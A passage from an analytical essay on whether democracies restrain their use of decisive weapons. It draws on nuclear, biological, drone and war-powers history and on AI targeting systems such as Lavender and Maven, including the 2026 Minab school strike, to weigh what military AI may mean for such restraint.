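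The United States could not have fought the Soviet army on the ground, because it had sent most of its soldiers home. Its armed forces shrank from about 12 million in 1945 to around 1.6 million in 1947. Families wanted their sons back, soldiers overseas held protests, and members of Congress passed on the complaints. This public pressure is the best evidence that democratic institutions restrained the United States during its atomic monopoly. By insisting on demobilisation, voters took away the means to follow up an attack on the Soviet Union, though they never considered whether to launch one.

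### Calls for preventive war

Some people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly while it lasted. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic" they would destroy the capacity of any country, other than a firm ally, that began to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leader of the campaign against nuclear weapons, argued for threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb. In 1948 Churchill, then out of office, privately urged American officials to threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany.

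In July 1948 Truman refused to let the military take custody of atomic bombs, telling defence officials that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. In September 1950, after his navy secretary had publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, Truman said on the radio that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries".

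Truman's officials gave both moral and practical reasons for not attacking the Soviet Union first. The best-known statement of them is NSC-68, a strategy paper that the National Security Council received in April 1950. It said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that the Soviet Union would survive the bombing and dominate most of Europe and Asia. As Schwartz (2024) notes, it also predicted that Americans would probably back their government in such a war, although many would doubt that the war was just, as would a larger proportion of people in allied countries. If that forecast was right, public opinion at home would not have prevented the war.

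The moral objections were probably sincere, since officials made them in secret papers. But nobody had to choose between morality and an easy victory, because there were military objections too. Officials also felt less urgency than they should have. Just before the first Soviet test became known, the CIA still thought it would most likely come in mid-1953.

A government with a large lead in AI might face a harder choice than the United States did during its nuclear monopoly. In 1948 the United States could destroy cities with atomic bombs, but it had no army to spare for occupying them. Powerful AI that could run weapons, factories and an occupation would provide much of what was missing. A government that could watch its rival's progress closely would also know when its advantage was about to end. The United States passed up a war it did not expect to win, which is little evidence of whether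 a democracy would pass up one it could win easily.

We don't know what Stalin would have done with the same monopoly. He imposed communist governments on eastern Europe without one, so we have good reason to be glad he never had it. The 1960s offer a closer comparison, because the United States and the Soviet Union, each far stronger than China, both considered a preventive attack on its nuclear programme and held back after consulting the other. In 1963 John F. Kennedy's administration explored whether Moscow would accept or join in action against the programme, and dropped the idea when the Soviets showed no interest. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to a Soviet strike. The Americans reacted coldly, and the Soviets did not attack.

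### The offer to give up the bomb

In 1946 the United States offered, on conditions, to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons, but scientists had already warned that the monopoly could not last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson so in September 1944. According to the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945*, Stimson told the cabinet that there was no secret to give away, since "the secret will give itself away", and Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson disagreed.

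Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, soon to head the new Atomic Energy Commission, oversaw a report proposing that an international authority should own uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could then use atomic energy only for harmless purposes, and inspectors would not have to guess what a national plant was for. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch added a condition that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

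Baruch presented his version on 14 June 1946. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, then discuss controls. Each plan required one side to trust the other. The Soviet Union would have to open its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had bombs under Baruch's plan, while Gromyko's would have the Americans disarm with no way of knowing whether the Soviets were building bombs. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out.

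The offer was more than most governments with a decisive weapon would have made, and Truman faced little public pressure to make it. It was also safe, because the plan let the United States keep its bombs until the final stage. The US Navy began atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific two weeks after Baruch's speech. Truman told Baruch that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure nobody else could arm. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and would probably have rejected any plan that opened his country to inspectors.

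Any agreement to limit AI would raise the same question of sequence that Baruch and Gromyko argued about. Amodei proposes that democracies first secure a lead and then negotiate with authoritarian governments, which is closer to Baruch's order than to Gromyko's.

### The nuclear taboo

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Fear of retaliation explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other, but it does not fully explain why the United States used none in Vietnam, which had no bomb, or why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using any. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that protest movements, the United Nations and non-nuclear countries stigmatized these weapons until using them became unthinkable. In her account, leaders at first feared the political backlash and later came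 to share the aversion.

Tannenwald's evidence comes from what American officials said to each other. In 1953, for example, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that world opinion ruled out using the bomb in Korea, and wanted to change that opinion. Dulles clearly did not share the taboo, but it still constrained him.

If the American public holds a taboo against using nuclear weapons, its opposition should not depend much on how useful the weapons would be, as Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) points out. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) gave Americans an invented news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on a nuclear weapon. The president could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles, which would kill about the same number of civilians. About a fifth of respondents preferred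 the nuclear strike when both options had a 90 per cent chance of success, and about half did when the conventional missiles' chance was only 45 per cent. Opponents of nuclear use mostly worried that it would set a precedent for attacks on the United States or its allies.

The scenario in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) was closer to the choice of 1945. Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls after 10,000 American soldiers have died. The president can march on Tehran, at a cost of 20,000 more American lives, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing Mashhad, its second-largest city. The researchers varied the weapon and the number of Iranian civilians it would kill:

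- With a nuclear bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians, about 56 per cent preferred the bombing to the invasion.
- With a nuclear bomb that would kill 2 million, about 48 per cent did.
- With conventional bombing that would kill 100,000, about two-thirds did.

Support depended somewhat on whether the weapon was nuclear and on how many people died, but killing twenty times as many people lowered it by only eight percentage points. About 60 per cent of respondents said they would approve if the president ordered a strike that killed 2 million people, so some would have supported a president who ordered a strike they would not have chosen themselves.

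Critics object that these stories are fictitious and leave out much of what people would hear in a real crisis. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) argue that the stories lack real political stakes. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the Iran experiment in 2020 and found people less willing to bomb the city if they had first answered questions about the laws of war. A president who wanted to use the bomb would hear arguments based on those laws from churches, allies and opposition politicians, though officials would also make the case for using it.

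Other surveys have found similar attitudes. *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?* (Koch and Wells, 2019) reports that a third of Americans would back a nuclear strike on North Korea. Schwartz ran experiments in the United States and India in which the attacker was either the respondent's own country or an ally or partner. He writes on Lawfare that between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use even when a foreign country launched the strike. None of the targets in his scenarios could have retaliated with a nuclear weapon. Again, public opinion seems to restrain nuclear use least when the opponent is weak.

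Tannenwald's theory may still hold, because she is mainly explaining the behaviour of leaders, and the surveys measure voters. Reid Pauly studied the records of Cold War war games in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) and found that the officials and experts who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, often for practical reasons such as the risk of escalation and damage to reputation. But if restraint depends on a small circle of leaders, elections do not guarantee it. The Soviet Union, China and North Korea never used nuclear weapons in war, and the only country that has, the United States, is a democracy. Fear of retaliation, concern for reputation and leaders' own aversion to the weapons seem to have prevented their use under very different kinds of government.

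### One person can order a launch

Truman responded to Nagasaki by taking control of the bomb himself. He said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. The early bombs had no locks, so whoever held one could set it off. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the weapons from the army to a civilian commission, and in September 1948 the National Security Council recorded that the decision to use them belonged to the president.

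Truman was as unwilling to share the decision to use the bomb with allies as with generals. In November 1950 he told reporters that using it in Korea was under "active consideration", and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to ask for a promise of consultation. According to Knight-Boyle, Truman agreed only to say that he wished to keep Attlee informed. State Department officials insisted in a 1951 paper that commitments to others should in no way limit the president's authority.

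That authority has barely changed, but the reasons for it have. Today's weapons have electronic locks, which prevent what Truman worried about, a lieutenant colonel using one on his own. The main argument now is that the president may have to decide very quickly. A Russian land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine perhaps half that. By the time officers had detected the launch and briefed the president, he might have less than ten minutes to choose a response before American missiles and communications came under attack. Congress could not meet in that time.

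According to the Congressional Research Service, to order a nuclear strike the US president chooses from a set of prepared plans, proves his identity with codes from a card he carries, and sends the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which launches the weapons. He may ask for advice, but he does not need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but doubts about legality would more likely lead to a discussion and a revised order than to a refusal.

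This reasoning about speed does not apply to a first strike, which leaves time to consult. Yet the same procedure covers it, and the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Bills before Congress would require a declaration of war or some other involvement of Congress before a first strike. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks they are unlikely to pass, even though 61 per cent of Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Supporters of the present system argue that allies rely on the American threat to respond to a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, and that having to consult Congress would make the threat less credible.

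A rule that one president made to prevent the use of nuclear weapons now lets any president use them quickly, and nobody voted on the change. The same could happen to rules for military AI. US policy has begun to set these by reserving the decision to use nuclear weapons for a human, but that human can be one person acting alone.

### Biological weapons: one treaty, two outcomes

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons and would destroy its stocks. The American programme was then 26 years old and had tested its weapons over large areas of the Pacific. No other country had offered to give up biological weapons in return. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce.

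Critics in Congress, the press and science had already pushed for a change in policy. Thousands of scientists petitioned the White House in 1967 to review its policy on chemical and biological weapons. In March 1968 a test of nerve agent in Utah went wrong, and thousands of sheep died on nearby ranches. The reporter Seymour Hersh published a book on the two programmes the same year. Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from New York, began pressing the army for answers after he saw a television documentary in early 1969. In July, nerve agent leaked at an American base on the Japanese island of Okinawa and injured more than 20 people. Congress then passed a law restricting open-air testing and the transport of such weapons, which Nixon signed six days before his announcement.

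Nearly all of these scandals involved chemical weapons, which Nixon did not give up. He promised only not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals, and he kept tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. The pressure from the scandals helps to explain why the government reviewed its policy in 1969, but it explains less well why Nixon gave up biological weapons rather than chemical ones.

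The review took six months and found no compelling military advantage in biological weapons. Infections take days to develop, wind can carry germs back towards friendly troops, and the effect is hard to predict. Nixon also already had a deterrent, telling his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the government and knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, argued that the United States was showing poorer countries that a cheap weapon of mass killing would work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* similarly argues that Nixon wanted other countries to believe the weapons were not worth having, after the Pacific trials had shown that they could kill on an enormous scale.

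Nixon could therefore give up the weapons mainly because they had little value, and domestic pressure affected when he did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some capability, but they did not fight for it as hard as they would have for missiles.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no system of inspection. The Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons, so biological weapons added as little to its security as to America's, but it expanded its programme anyway. From about 1973 an organisation called Biopreparat, which pretended to make medicines and vaccines, developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

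An accident exposed part of the programme but did not stop it. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died downwind. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The cover-up lasted until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility for the outbreak. The accident in Utah, by contrast, had led to questions in Congress within about a year.

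Institutions probably did more to make the American renunciation last than to bring it about. A programme of comparable size would have needed money from Congress every year, and thousands of scientists would have had to keep it from reporters. But the executive did not fully obey its own order. In 1975 the Church Committee revealed that CIA employees had secretly kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, despite Nixon's instruction to destroy it. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. The agencies described the research as defensive, but critics thought some of it came close to breaking the treaty. The toxin stockpile and this doubtful research were both far smaller in scale than Biopreparat.

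This is the strongest evidence here that democracies restrain themselves better than autocracies, because both governments had similar military reasons and accepted the same treaty. But it covers only one pair of countries, and it concerns a weapon that the generals could do without and a programme that needed a large workforce, which was likely to leak. Generals probably could not do without military AI, and it probably would not need such a workforce.

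## Do weapons that spare a country's own soldiers weaken restraint?

In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that a republic would hesitate to go to war because the citizens who had to consent would also have to fight and pay for it. Critics of drones and military robots conclude from this that if voters restrain governments because wars kill people they know, a weapon that keeps those people out of danger removes part of the restraint. Leaders who expect less anger at home may start more wars, or let small ones run for years.

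### Casualties and public support

John Mueller found in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties increased tenfold. Support therefore fell as much between 1,000 and 10,000 casualties as between 10,000 and 100,000. If the same pattern held today, using machines to cut American casualties from 10,000 to 100 would preserve about 30 points of public support for a war.

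This account is probably too mechanical. Total casualties can only rise as a war goes on, so Mueller's curve may partly reflect people getting tired of a long war. *Success Matters* (Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler, 2006) found that Americans were much more willing to tolerate deaths in Iraq when they expected to win.

The Vietnam draft lottery is cleaner evidence that personal risk matters. In December 1969 officials drew birth dates at random to decide which young men the army would call up first. In *Caught in the Draft* (2011), Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker compared men with low numbers, who were likely to be called up, to men with high numbers. Those with low numbers turned more strongly against the war, and some of the difference in their politics lasted for decades. Because the numbers were random, the risk itself must have caused the difference.

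Public support can be much higher for bombing from the air than for sending troops. In a CNN poll in September 2014, 76 per cent of Americans favoured more air strikes against Islamic State, but 38 per cent favoured sending ground troops. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran experiments that varied how the United States would carry out an attack. People were generally more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops, but replacing piloted aircraft with drones made much less difference.

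Drones continued a change that bombers had begun, letting a country fight with less risk to its own soldiers. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat, and killed about 500 civilians. The campaign continued even though the US House of Representatives split 213–213 on whether to authorise it.

Americans also object to drone strikes far more when the target is an American citizen. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 65 per cent supported strikes on suspected terrorists abroad, but only 41 per cent did if the suspect was an American citizen living abroad, and 13 per cent if the citizen was in the United States. This fits Sagan and Valentino's survey about Iran, in which many Americans preferred bombing a city to losing more American soldiers.

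Casualties among their own soldiers restrain autocracies less than democracies. By mid-2025, British and Ukrainian estimates put Russia's killed and wounded in Ukraine at more than a million, and the losses had not forced Vladimir Putin to stop. If machines did the fighting for both kinds of government, democracies would lose more restraint than autocracies, and the difference between the two would shrink.

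Unmanned weapons can also make a crisis easier to contain. Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games for *Wargame of Drones* (2022) and found that players were more willing to send drones than piloted aircraft on risky missions, but retaliated less when the enemy shot one down. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory attack that he said might have killed 150 people, because it was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". That decision would have been much harder to defend at home if a pilot had died.

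### Drone strikes since 2002

The United States first used a drone to kill someone away from a recognised battlefield in 2002, in Yemen. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, counted 57 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under George W. Bush and 563 under Barack Obama, most of them by drones. In his first term, Donald Trump loosened Obama's rules on whom US forces could target. Strikes in Somalia rose from about 14 in 2016 to 63 in 2019. Strikes fell under Joe Biden, who tightened the rules again. They rose sharply after Trump returned to office, with more than 100 in Somalia in 2025.

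Drone strikes increased under Obama partly because the military and the CIA had more drones. It is hard to know what presidents would have done without them. If the alternative was an invasion, drones saved lives. In Pakistan, the alternative was usually to do much less. American commandos raided a Pakistani village in September 2008, and the outcry there was so great that the United States mounted very few other ground raids, but it went on to launch hundreds of drone strikes. This is good evidence that drones allowed killing that the government would not have attempted with soldiers, though the objections to ground raids came from Pakistan rather than from American voters.

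Estimates of civilian deaths differ widely. In July 2016 the Obama administration said that 473 strikes outside war zones since 2009 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. The Bureau estimated that between 380 and 801 civilians had died in the same period. The government had intelligence that reporters lacked, but it had an interest in classifying the dead as fighters. It did not publish a list of strikes that outsiders could compare with their own.

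The rules on disclosure changed with the president. Obama first discussed the strikes in Pakistan publicly in January 2012, almost eight years after they began. His July 2016 executive order required an annual count of strikes, including the CIA's, and of the resulting deaths. Trump revoked that requirement in March 2019. A 2017 law still required the Pentagon to report civilian deaths each year, but it did not cover the CIA.

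Courts mostly refused to judge the strikes. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American preacher in Yemen whom officials had put on a kill list. The judge ruled that the father lacked standing and that the decision belonged to the elected branches. A drone killed al-Awlaki in September 2011. In 2017 an appeals court rejected a lawsuit by a Yemeni family who had lost two relatives in a strike. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this, but she called congressional oversight "a joke—and a bad one at that" and asked who would check the government's power if judges did not.

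That was a little harsh, since staff of the intelligence committees regularly watched recordings of CIA strikes. In 2013, Rand Paul spoke in the Senate for almost 13 hours and got the administration to state that the president could not use a drone to kill an American on American soil who was not fighting. But in 2014 Congress blocked Obama's plan to transfer the CIA's strikes to the armed forces, a change that would probably have made the strikes easier for the public to follow.

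### Libya: a war without "hostilities"

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without Congress's approval to report within 48 hours, and to withdraw them after 60 days (90 in some cases) unless Congress authorises the operation. It does not define "hostilities", but the House committee that drafted it meant the word to be broader than armed conflict and to include a confrontation "in which no shots have been fired", as quoted in Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026). In 1975, the executive gave Congress a narrower definition, in which American units had to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire".

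This definition of hostilities requires an exchange between two sides, so the safer a weapon keeps its users, the less likely its use is to count as hostilities, however many people it kills.

In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing Libya to stop Muammar Gaddafi from crushing a revolt. Obama reported this to Congress, and the 60 days ran out on 20 May without authorisation. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, the office Goldsmith once headed, thought the law applied. Obama sided instead with Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser. Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, gave four reasons why the operation did not amount to hostilities:

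- American forces had a limited mission in support of NATO.
- They had suffered no casualties and faced no "threat of significant U.S. casualties".
- Without American ground troops, the fighting was unlikely to escalate.
- The United States was using limited means, mainly attacks on air defences and strikes by Predator drones.

Most of these reasons depend on keeping Americans away from the fighting. Koh insisted that his theory was not indifferent to foreign lives, and pointed out that Gaddafi was the greater danger to Libyans. He also drew on earlier presidents' readings of the law, and several leaders of Congress agreed with him. John Kerry, the Senate committee's chairman, had said a few days before that "No American is being shot at". But Koh accepted in his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011), that American forces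 were in an armed conflict under international law. His position was therefore that the country was in an armed conflict but not in hostilities, the reverse of what the House committee had intended.

Congress objected to the Libya operation but did not stop it. On 3 June the House voted 268–145 to rebuke Obama for failing to justify it (WYSO, 2011). Three weeks later, according to PBS NewsHour's *House Votes Show Mixed Feelings on Libya Mission* (2011), the House voted 295–123 against authorising the mission, then 238–180 against restricting its funding. Some opponents of the war voted against the restriction because it would still have allowed funding for refuelling and intelligence. Kerry's committee approved a text that called the operation hostilities, but the text never became law.

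The campaign ended in October with Gaddafi's death. Human Rights Watch later documented 72 civilians killed by NATO strikes. In June, Gallup had found that 46 per cent of Americans disapproved of the war and 39 per cent approved. The safety of American troops had therefore not made the war popular, but it seems to have made the opposition easy to ignore, because few voters had a son or daughter in danger.

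### The boat strikes and the Iran war

In September 2025 Trump's second administration began bombing boats it accused of smuggling drugs, first in the Caribbean and later also in the Pacific. The strikes had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. As the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorized hostilities passed in November, an official told *The Washington Post* that the strikes were not hostilities. The reasoning, quoted in Just Security, was that the operation consisted of "precise strikes conducted largely by unmanned aerial vehicles" launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger anyone on the ships.

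This argument repeated Koh's points about low risk to Americans and limited means, but without the circumstances he had relied on. In Libya, an alliance had acted under a United Nations mandate against an army that was attacking civilians. The crews of the boats mostly could not shoot back. In November a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 29 per cent of Americans supported killing suspected traffickers without a trial and 51 per cent opposed it. Resolutions to end the strikes still failed in both chambers.

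| Operation | Why the administration said the 60-day limit did not apply | Votes in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2011 | Americans faced little risk, and the mission and means were limited | House refused to authorise it (123–295) and to restrict funding (180–238) |
| Boat strikes, 2025 | Drones and distant ships kept Americans out of reach | Resolutions to stop them failed in the Senate (48–51) and House (210–216) |
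| Iran, 2026 | A ceasefire had ended the hostilities | Both chambers voted to end the war in June; later attempts failed in the Senate (47–49, 49–50 and 48–51) |

The administration could not easily make the same claim about Iran. The United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February 2026, and Iran hit back at American bases across the region. By early May it had killed 13 American service members. Katherine Yon Ebright of the Brennan Center told Ynet that the war plainly did not fit the excuse that fighting was too light to count as hostilities. Trump instead wrote to Congress on 1 May that hostilities had begun but had "terminated" with a ceasefire on 7 April, and that there had been "no exchange of fire" since. He was still relying on the old definition of hostilities, but now to argue that they had ended.

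The claim was also false. The US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and on 19 April a destroyer fired on an Iranian ship and marines seized it. In Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, Goldsmith rejected the administration's argument but noted that presidents of both parties have long read the law opportunistically. He added that courts have never enforced the law, but he thinks it still matters a little because it lets opponents force votes and object in legal terms.

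Opponents used that power repeatedly. On 23 June the Senate voted 50–48 for a resolution, already passed by the House, directing Trump to end the war with Iran. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that it was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had told a president to remove forces from hostilities. ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that the White House said the resolution had "no significance". Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, most lawyers have thought that Congress can't bind a president with a resolution he has no chance to veto. Congress therefore needs two-thirds of both chambers to end a war over his objection.

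Trump declared the ceasefire over in July. The House voted against the war again that month and in September, but the Senate did not. In November Republicans suffered sweeping election defeats, which The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* describes as largely tied to the war. Sixteen days after the election, the Senate rejected another war-powers resolution. IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026) counts this as the Senate's fifteenth vote on the subject. Senators said that by then 23 Americans had died and the war had cost at least $47 billion.

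The contrast with the boats supports the argument that restraint is stronger when a country's own people are harmed. Both operations were unpopular, but majorities in both chambers opposed only the war with Iran, which killed Americans and raised their fuel prices. The operations also differed enormously in size, so deaths alone cannot explain the difference in opposition. The Iran war also suggests that protecting soldiers will not always protect a president, because 23 deaths is a small number compared with the wars Mueller studied. Much of the anger was about prices, which rose because shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had largely stopped, and a country using only robots would have had the same problem.

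Voters punished the president's party, but more than eight months after the war began. Congress had not cut off funding for the war by then, although two Democratic representatives said they would oppose any government funding after 11 December that did not bar offensive operations in Iran. If AI helped to win a war in a week, the war would be over before voters or Congress could respond in these ways.

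### Software that proposes targets in Gaza

AI targeting systems propose or rank targets for people to approve. They save analysts' time more than soldiers' lives, so the limit they remove is how fast analysts can find targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that one such system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war.

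Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, is the most detailed account of the systems Israel used in the war that began in October 2023. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described software called Lavender that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It was trained on data about known militants to detect features such as sharing a chat group with one or changing phones often. It marked as many as 37,000 people. Another system, The Gospel, proposed buildings as targets, and a third, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home.

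According to these sources, the army approved Lavender's lists for general use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The sources also said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

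If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people with little or no connection to an armed group. That error rate covers only identification. A correctly identified man might have left the house before the bomb fell, and his family and neighbours were not targets. One officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 18 years at an hour each. The review was formally a check, but an officer could hardly have found the software's mistakes in 20 seconds.

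The army denied much of this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It had earlier acknowledged using The Gospel to produce targets quickly.

The claimed error rate and review time rest on the anonymous sources, and the army did not release the sample needed to check them. The evidence for permissive rules is stronger. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024, from its own interviews and documents, that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. People set that limit, and software made it possible to apply it thousands of times. By the end of 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more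 than 70,000 dead, without separating fighters from civilians.

In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the army could kill a militant in such attacks only on well-founded, carefully verified information, and had to investigate independently afterwards. Twenty seconds is hard to reconcile with careful verification. V-Dem also downgraded Israel from a liberal to an electoral democracy for 2023.

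### The school at Minab

American forces used AI targeting on a large scale in Iran. The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, writes that the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The system included Claude, the model made by Amodei's company, Anthropic. Maven combines radar, satellite images and intercepted communications, and can propose which unit should attack and with what weapon. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes.

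That same day, American missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll range from about 150 to 175, including at least 120 children. Trump blamed Iran. In March, the American military's preliminary findings pointed to out-of-date targeting data, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The school stood beside a military base and had once been part of it, but satellite images showed that it had since gained its own walls and entrance. An analyst had noted changes there years earlier, but in a system that was not connected to the one the planners used.

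People disagree about how much to blame the software. Semafor's sources blamed the humans who had failed to update the data. According to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that investigators also blamed overreliance on AI and staffing cuts at the Pentagon office meant to protect civilians. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) noted that in late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, while a UN mission had counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

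Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians. The military made those earlier mistakes without AI. Maven could still have contributed to the mistake at Minab, because an office that checks ten targets a day can catch an old map that it would miss if it had a thousand targets to check. The executive removed some of the staff who checked targets while buying software that greatly increased the number of targets to check.

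### Precision and records

The best argument for remote weapons is that they can reduce civilian deaths in war. A drone crew can watch a house for hours and wait for a family to leave, whereas frightened soldiers in a street often shoot first. Downes argues that democracies have attacked civilians partly to spare their own troops. If so, a government whose machines did the fighting would have less reason to attack civilians.

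US drone strikes in Pakistan provide some evidence that rules and scrutiny can reduce civilian deaths even when the weapons change little. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 128 strikes in 2010, which killed between 89 and 197 civilians, and 27 strikes in 2013, which killed between none and four. That is roughly one civilian per strike in 2010 and at most about one for every seven strikes in 2013. Drones did not change nearly that much in three years. Obama's administration had become more careful about when to fire, and in May 2013 it adopted a rule that required near certainty that no civilians would die. Precise weapons made the improvement possible, but the rule and the scrutiny that led to it seem to have mattered more.

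Drone strikes can be more dangerous to civilians than strikes by piloted aircraft. Larry Lewis, who studied classified American data on Afghanistan from 2010 and 2011, found that drone strikes there were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties. He and Sarah Holewinski suggested that drone crews needed better training in avoiding civilian casualties. Precision also does little to protect civilians when the target is wrong, as at Minab, where the missiles appear to have hit the target their planners chose.

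AI might help the military choose targets. Software could compare new satellite images of every proposed target with old ones and flag a new wall or a playground. No staff of analysts has time to do this. *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that after Minab, US Central Command tightened its procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence. This is sensible, but whether it works depends on the software. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Current systems are probably much better, but the military has published no comparable figures for Iran.

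Remote weapons also record what their operators saw, and AI systems can log what they recommended and who approved it. After the Kabul strike in 2021, the Pentagon defended the attack for more than two weeks, until *The New York Times* used security camera footage to show that the man the military had followed was an aid worker. The Pentagon then admitted the mistake but punished nobody. The *Times* also obtained, partly by suing, more than 1,300 of the military's own assessments of reported civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. None included a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action.

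Autocracies also record their attacks. Russian units have posted videos of their drones hunting civilians in the Ukrainian city of Kherson. In 2025, a UN commission drew on such videos to conclude that the attacks were crimes against humanity, but no Russian court or legislature took up the evidence.

American legislators did respond to a recording from the first of the boat strikes, on 2 September 2025, which showed a second attack killing two survivors as they clung to the wreckage. *The Washington Post* revealed the second attack almost three months later, and a few members of Congress then watched the video in private. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, refused to release it in full. That December, Congress passed a defence law that withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees the unedited recordings.

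## Does AI remove the people whose refusal restrains a government?

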